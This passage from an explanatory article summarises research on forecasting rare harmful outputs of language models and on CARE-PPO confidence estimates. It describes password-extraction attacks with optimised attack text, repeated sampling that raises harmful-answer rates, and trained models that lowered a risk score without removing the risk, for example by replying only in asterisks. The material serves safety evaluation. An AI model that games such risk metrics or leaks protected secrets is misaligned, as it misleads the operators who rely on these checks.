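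The same is true of repeated attempts with one prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Some of the increase may come from mistakes by the model that judged the answers. Even if every answer were safe, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests.

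The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure $p$ for each of $M$ test prompts and convert it to a risk score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The $i$-th highest gets a rarity of $i/(M+1)$.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, $\log(\text{rarity}) \approx a\psi + b$.
4. For $n$ deployed prompts, extend the line to a rarity of $1/n$ and read off the score:

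$$\psi_{\text{worst}} = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Suppose a company tests 999 prompts. The highest score then has a rarity of 1 in 1,000, and the tenth highest a rarity of 1 in 100. Suppose also that these two prompts have failure probabilities of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$, and that the other eight scores lie on the line between them. The line has $a = -5.68$ and $b = -19.52$. For a million deployed prompts, $\log n$ is 13.82, and the forecast is a score of about −1.00:

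| Rarity | Risk score | Failure probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 0.065 | forecast |

The company should therefore expect the worst of the million prompts to cause a failure about 6.5% of the time. If users send each prompt once, the line implies roughly one failure in total. The 999 test prompts, run once each, would almost certainly have produced none.

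Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line. The highest values in a large sample often follow one of a few standard patterns. In one of these, the logarithm of the probability of exceeding a value falls in a straight line as the value rises.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on closed Claude models, with prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 deployment prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. The deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, about the same ratio as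 in the example above.

Measuring $p$ can be expensive. When the failure is a particular word or sentence, the model's token probabilities give $p$ directly. When many different replies would count as harmful, a tester has to sample replies, and a probability of $10^{-4}$ takes tens of thousands of samples to measure well. Angell and colleagues reduced this number with importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies common, sampled $k$ replies $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration:

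$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i\,\frac{\pi_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{\pi_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the probability of the reply under each version. If 250 of 500 replies are harmful, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is $0.5/5{,}000 = 10^{-4}$. The method requires access to the model's internals, which operators of open-weight models have. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, compares importance sampling with extrapolation from a model's internal activations. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer to forecast from scores because deliberately producing many severe failures could be dangerous.

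### When the line is wrong

The forecast assumes that the scores continue along the same line beyond the test. It will be too high if they level off and too low if they rise faster. It also assumes that the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures.

A rare kind of prompt can break the second assumption. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that works on the model half the time. The 999 test prompts have a 1% chance of including one, so the line will usually reflect only ordinary prompts. A million deployed prompts will include about ten of them, and the true worst case is 50% instead of the forecast 6.5%.

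Even when both assumptions hold, the forecast is imprecise because it depends on which prompts happened to be in the test. It also tends to be too high. With 44 test prompts and scores that lie exactly on a line, the average forecast for the worst of 891 deployed prompts is about right for the worst of 2,400.

Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on 85,601 real prompts that the WildChat collection of chatbot conversations marks as toxic. The risk was the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open-weight models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, with 44 test prompts and several deployment sizes. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some sizes. At the size where a model's forecast was worst, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder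 to forecast. Among the Gemma 3 models, this ratio was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

Those factors apply to very small tests. A separate analysis of Qwen3-0.6B used similar prompts, with ten times as many deployed prompts as test prompts. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000, so an operator cannot fix the forecast by always adding the same safety margin.

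If a model's scores on common prompts carry no information about its scores on rare ones, no formula can use them to forecast the rare scores. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model.

### Training on the forecast error

The training needs many sets of prompts, each large enough to stand in for a deployment. At every step, software splits each set at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, makes a forecast from the first and compares it with the highest scores in the second. The loss is the weighted sum of the squared errors:

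$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} w_j\,\big(\text{forecast}_j - \text{actual}_j\big)^2$$

Here $j = 1$ is the highest deployment score, $j = 2$ the next highest, and so on through all the scores rarer than anything in the test set. The weights $w_j$ give each tenfold range of deployment sizes equal importance. A second term in the loss penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

The random splits matter because, when the researchers kept each split fixed, the model learned to raise the scores of the particular prompts in the test set without changing the scores of the deployment prompts. The loss was therefore orders of magnitude higher on new sets of prompts than on the training sets.

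Training on the loss alone could also make the model more dangerous. Suppose the forecast is one in a million and the true worst case is one in a hundred. Training could close this gap by making the risky prompt safer or by making the test prompts riskier. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore added a rule that each score may influence the weights only in the direction that lowers it. Since all scores depend on the same weights, an update can still raise some of them, so they also measured the risk after training.

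Without the rule, an early version of the training with fixed splits reduced the squared error on new prompts from 2.9 to 0.33, but raised the highest probability of failure from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the rule, the same version lowered the risk but made the forecast worse. The final version, which has the rule, fresh splits and longer training, improved both.

### The password game, the gridworld and real prompts

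In the password game, Qwen3-0.6B's system prompt contains a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it. Users try to extract the password, and the risk is the probability that the model's next token is the password. About 0.3% of the prompts end in text that an automated attack optimised against the model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, but a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. The researchers trained low-rank adapters on 33 passwords and tested them on 7 others.

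In the gridworld, the agent is a small neural network that moves through an 8 by 8 grid towards a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but about one in 650 has many. The risk is the agent's regret, the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best possible.

For real prompts, they returned to the toxic ones from WildChat and used a gentler form of the training. This form lets a score that has fallen rise again, up to its original value. It also discourages squeezing the scores together, which would reduce the error without straightening the line.

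| | Password game | Gridworld | Toxic user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and deployment prompts or layouts | 44 and 891 | 96 and 1,920 | 250 and 2,050 |
| Cut in squared forecast error | about 60-fold | 14-fold | 3.3-fold (median) |
| Change in the worst case | leak probability down by about 40 orders of magnitude | regret down to 1/3.5 | probability down about 50-fold |
| Ordinary behaviour | 14 to 16 of 16 replies normal in each run | average reward up 27% | 79 of 80 replies normal |

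The errors for the two language tasks are measured on a logarithmic scale and squared, so reductions in them overstate the improvement an operator would see. In the password game, the typical forecast went from wrong by a factor of about 57 to wrong by a factor of about 1.8. A 3.3-fold cut in the squared error would turn a forecast that is 30 times too low into one that is about 6.5 times too low, which is useful but would still leave an operator needing a wide margin.

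The password result has little practical value as a forecast, although it looks the most impressive. After training, the highest leak probability was around $10^{-40}$, which is so small that it doesn't matter to a company whether the forecast is off by a factor of 2 or 57. Fine-tuning the model simply to leak less lowered the risk by about as much as this training did. That fine-tuning and correcting the original model's forecasts with a formula fitted to the training passwords each cut the forecast error less than sixfold.

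The stronger argument for the new method in this game is its milder side effects. Models fine-tuned only to leak less answered between 0 and 9 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, compared with 15 for the untrained model, and most often stopped after their reasoning without replying. The comparison depends on where one measures the change. By KL divergence, the new method changed the model over a hundred times less at the first generated token, which opens the reasoning, but only about half as much at the first token of a reply without reasoning.

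The gentler training is closer to what an operator would need because it leaves risks large enough to matter. In a harder version of the password game, it cut the forecast error by a factor of 4.4 and the highest leak probability by a factor of about 400. It also improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of real prompts.

The gridworld results give weaker support. Training the agent simply to earn more reward cut the forecast error 15-fold, slightly more than training on the forecast did. Training on the forecast did better only after the researchers also applied a correction formula to both sets of forecasts, which brought its cut to 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for training on reward. Training on the forecast did raise the average reward more and lower the worst regret further.

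### A better forecast from a broken model

Schwarzer and Niekum used the stronger form of training in their first runs on the toxic prompts, and the forecasts improved by average factors of 4.75 to 326 across four model sizes. But when they sent ordinary prompts to trained models of three sizes, they got no usable replies. Most of the replies consisted of asterisks, and a model that begins every reply with asterisks hardly ever begins one with an offensive word.

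The penalty meant to protect ordinary behaviour missed this because it compared the models at the token that opens Qwen3's reasoning, while the risk score used the first token of a reply with reasoning switched off. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method. An operator who checked only the forecast error, the risk and the penalty would have approved the models, so someone also has to read the models' replies in every mode that customers will use.

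Training against a risk score can also lower the score without removing the risk. The password score covers only the first token, so a model could lower it by revealing the password later in the reply. To check for this, the researchers generated 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token. The trained model leaked it in none. The researchers also applied five forecasting methods that the training had not used, and the results improved by factors of 153 to 632, so the training had not merely exploited a quirk of one formula. However, the five methods are closely related, and this test would not reveal a weakness they share.

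### Size, artificial tasks and changing inputs

The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters. In the harder password game, the stronger training cut the error by an average of at least 131-fold at each of the four model sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion, but the reductions in the three runs at 8 billion ranged from 6-fold to 224-fold. The researchers built both main tasks so that the original forecast would usually fail, which left much room for improvement. The real prompts all came from one collection, and the failure consisted of a single word.

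A business could compute the probability of some failures. For example, when a customer asks for a 300-euro refund, a shop could compute how likely its model is to start a call to the refund tool instead of passing the request to a person. This would be much harder for a failure that develops over 50 turns, because the whole conversation affects the risk.

The inputs may also change after the test. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this by drawing the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the others. The original model's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training on splits with the same mismatch cut the error about 59-fold, but this required samples of the deployment prompts, which nobody has when the change is unforeseen.

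Small changes in wording can matter as much as new kinds of attack. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sets of prompts can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. An operator therefore needs to repeat the forecast on recent prompts rather than rely on a general check that traffic looks the same.

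Training also requires scores for large sets of prompts, and a company that has those for its own deployment can measure the worst case directly. The method makes more sense for a company that needs many forecasts from small tests. A firm that provides support agents to hundreds of shops could train on large sets from some of its clients, then test each new client's agent on a few dozen prompts. Nobody has tried this, and the researchers only tested new sets of the same kinds they had trained on.

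### A confidence estimate for each answer

An operator cannot use a worst-case forecast to decide which answers to check. In *From Critic to Confidence* (July 2026), Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues trained models whose answers come with a confidence estimate. Their method, CARE-PPO, uses a part of reinforcement learning that developers normally discard after training.

Composer and Bolt learned by comparing several attempts at the same task. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, instead trains a second model, the value model or critic, to predict the reward. An attempt that earns more than the value model predicted becomes more likely, and one that earns less becomes less likely. The value model learns by reducing its squared error:

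$$\mathcal{L}_V = (V - R)^2$$

Here $V$ is the value model's prediction and $R$ is the reward. If similar attempts earn different rewards, the prediction with the lowest average loss is the mean of those rewards. So when the reward depends on how far an answer is from the truth, the value model learns to estimate how good an answer is likely to be.

Dhaliwal and colleagues used two tasks with numerical answers. The model either estimates the carbohydrates in a meal from a description, which people with diabetes need to choose an insulin dose, or estimates the price of a household appliance from its listing. With $\xi$ as the size of the error, one version of the reward is simply $-\xi$. The other is

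$$R = \alpha\, e^{-\xi^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

with $\sigma = 10$. Dividing the value model's prediction by $\alpha$ gives a confidence between 0 and 1. An answer that is 7.5 grams off corresponds to 0.75, and one that is 30 grams off to 0.01.

The researchers compared these rewards with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with a PPO reward that only marks answers as close enough or not. They judged the confidence estimates by discarding the least confident answers step by step and measuring the average error of the rest. The ranking error in the table is the gap between this result and that of a perfect ranking, so lower is better. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

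| Training | Carbohydrate error (grams) | Ranking error | Price error (dollars) | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 5.96 | 18.6 | 11.89 |
| SFT | 9.5 | 4.42 | 11.6 | 7.05 |
| PPO, close enough or not | 12.4 | 2.93 | 15.0 | 2.94 |
| CARE-PPO, reward $-\xi$ | 11.4 | 2.59 | 12.7 | 2.86 |
| CARE-PPO, bell-shaped reward | 10.4 | 2.58 | 13.6 | 2.52 |

The PPO rows use the value model's estimates. The first two rows have no value model, so they show the best of four other estimates, taken from token probabilities or from asking the model how confident it is. SFT gave the most accurate answers, so a company that never checks answers would do better with it. If staff review the least confident answers, CARE-PPO could leave fewer large errors. Most of CARE-PPO's advantage in ranking comes from having a value model at all, since the simple reward gave nearly the same ranking error.

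These figures do not show that the confidence values are calibrated, because they depend only on the order of those values. Halving every value would leave the ranking error unchanged. A value near 0.5 is also ambiguous. It could mean that the answer is probably about 12 grams off, or that it has a 50% chance of being exact and a 50% chance of being more than 30 grams off. The second case is more dangerous for someone choosing an insulin dose.

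The order held up fairly well when the inputs changed. On meal descriptions in five other languages, the 8-billion-parameter model with the bell-shaped reward had a ranking error of 5.76, compared with 12.23 for SFT. But the model's average error more than doubled, to about 24 grams. A clinic that chose a confidence threshold using English meal descriptions would have to check whether it still flagged the bad answers.

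Dhaliwal and colleagues also sent the carbohydrate models 500 unrelated requests, such as writing a limerick, and had GPT-4o-mini count how often they treated the request as a meal:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.8% |
| SFT | 73.0% | 33.2% |
| PPO, close enough or not | 1.0% | 12.0% |
| CARE-PPO, reward $-\xi$ | 29.2% | 16.8% |
| CARE-PPO, bell-shaped reward | 7.6% | 11.2% |

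After SFT, the smaller model gave a carbohydrate content of 23.53 grams for a limerick about a fan of the Zelda video games. SFT did not make the larger model worse, so the damage may depend on the model. The researchers suspect that the reward $-\xi$ did worse than the other PPO rewards because a reply without a number received −500, so almost any guess scored better than none. A company that wants its model to decline unsuitable requests should include such requests in training and reward the model for declining them.

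The value model added only 2.4% to the response time, because it processes the finished answer once instead of generating text. But it starts as a copy of the same Qwen model, so an operator has to keep a second model in memory. The experiments covered models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and answers whose error could be measured. For a decision such as whether to grant a refund, a company would probably have to use a reward based only on whether the answer is right or wrong. That kind of reward also produced a useful ranking in the experiments.
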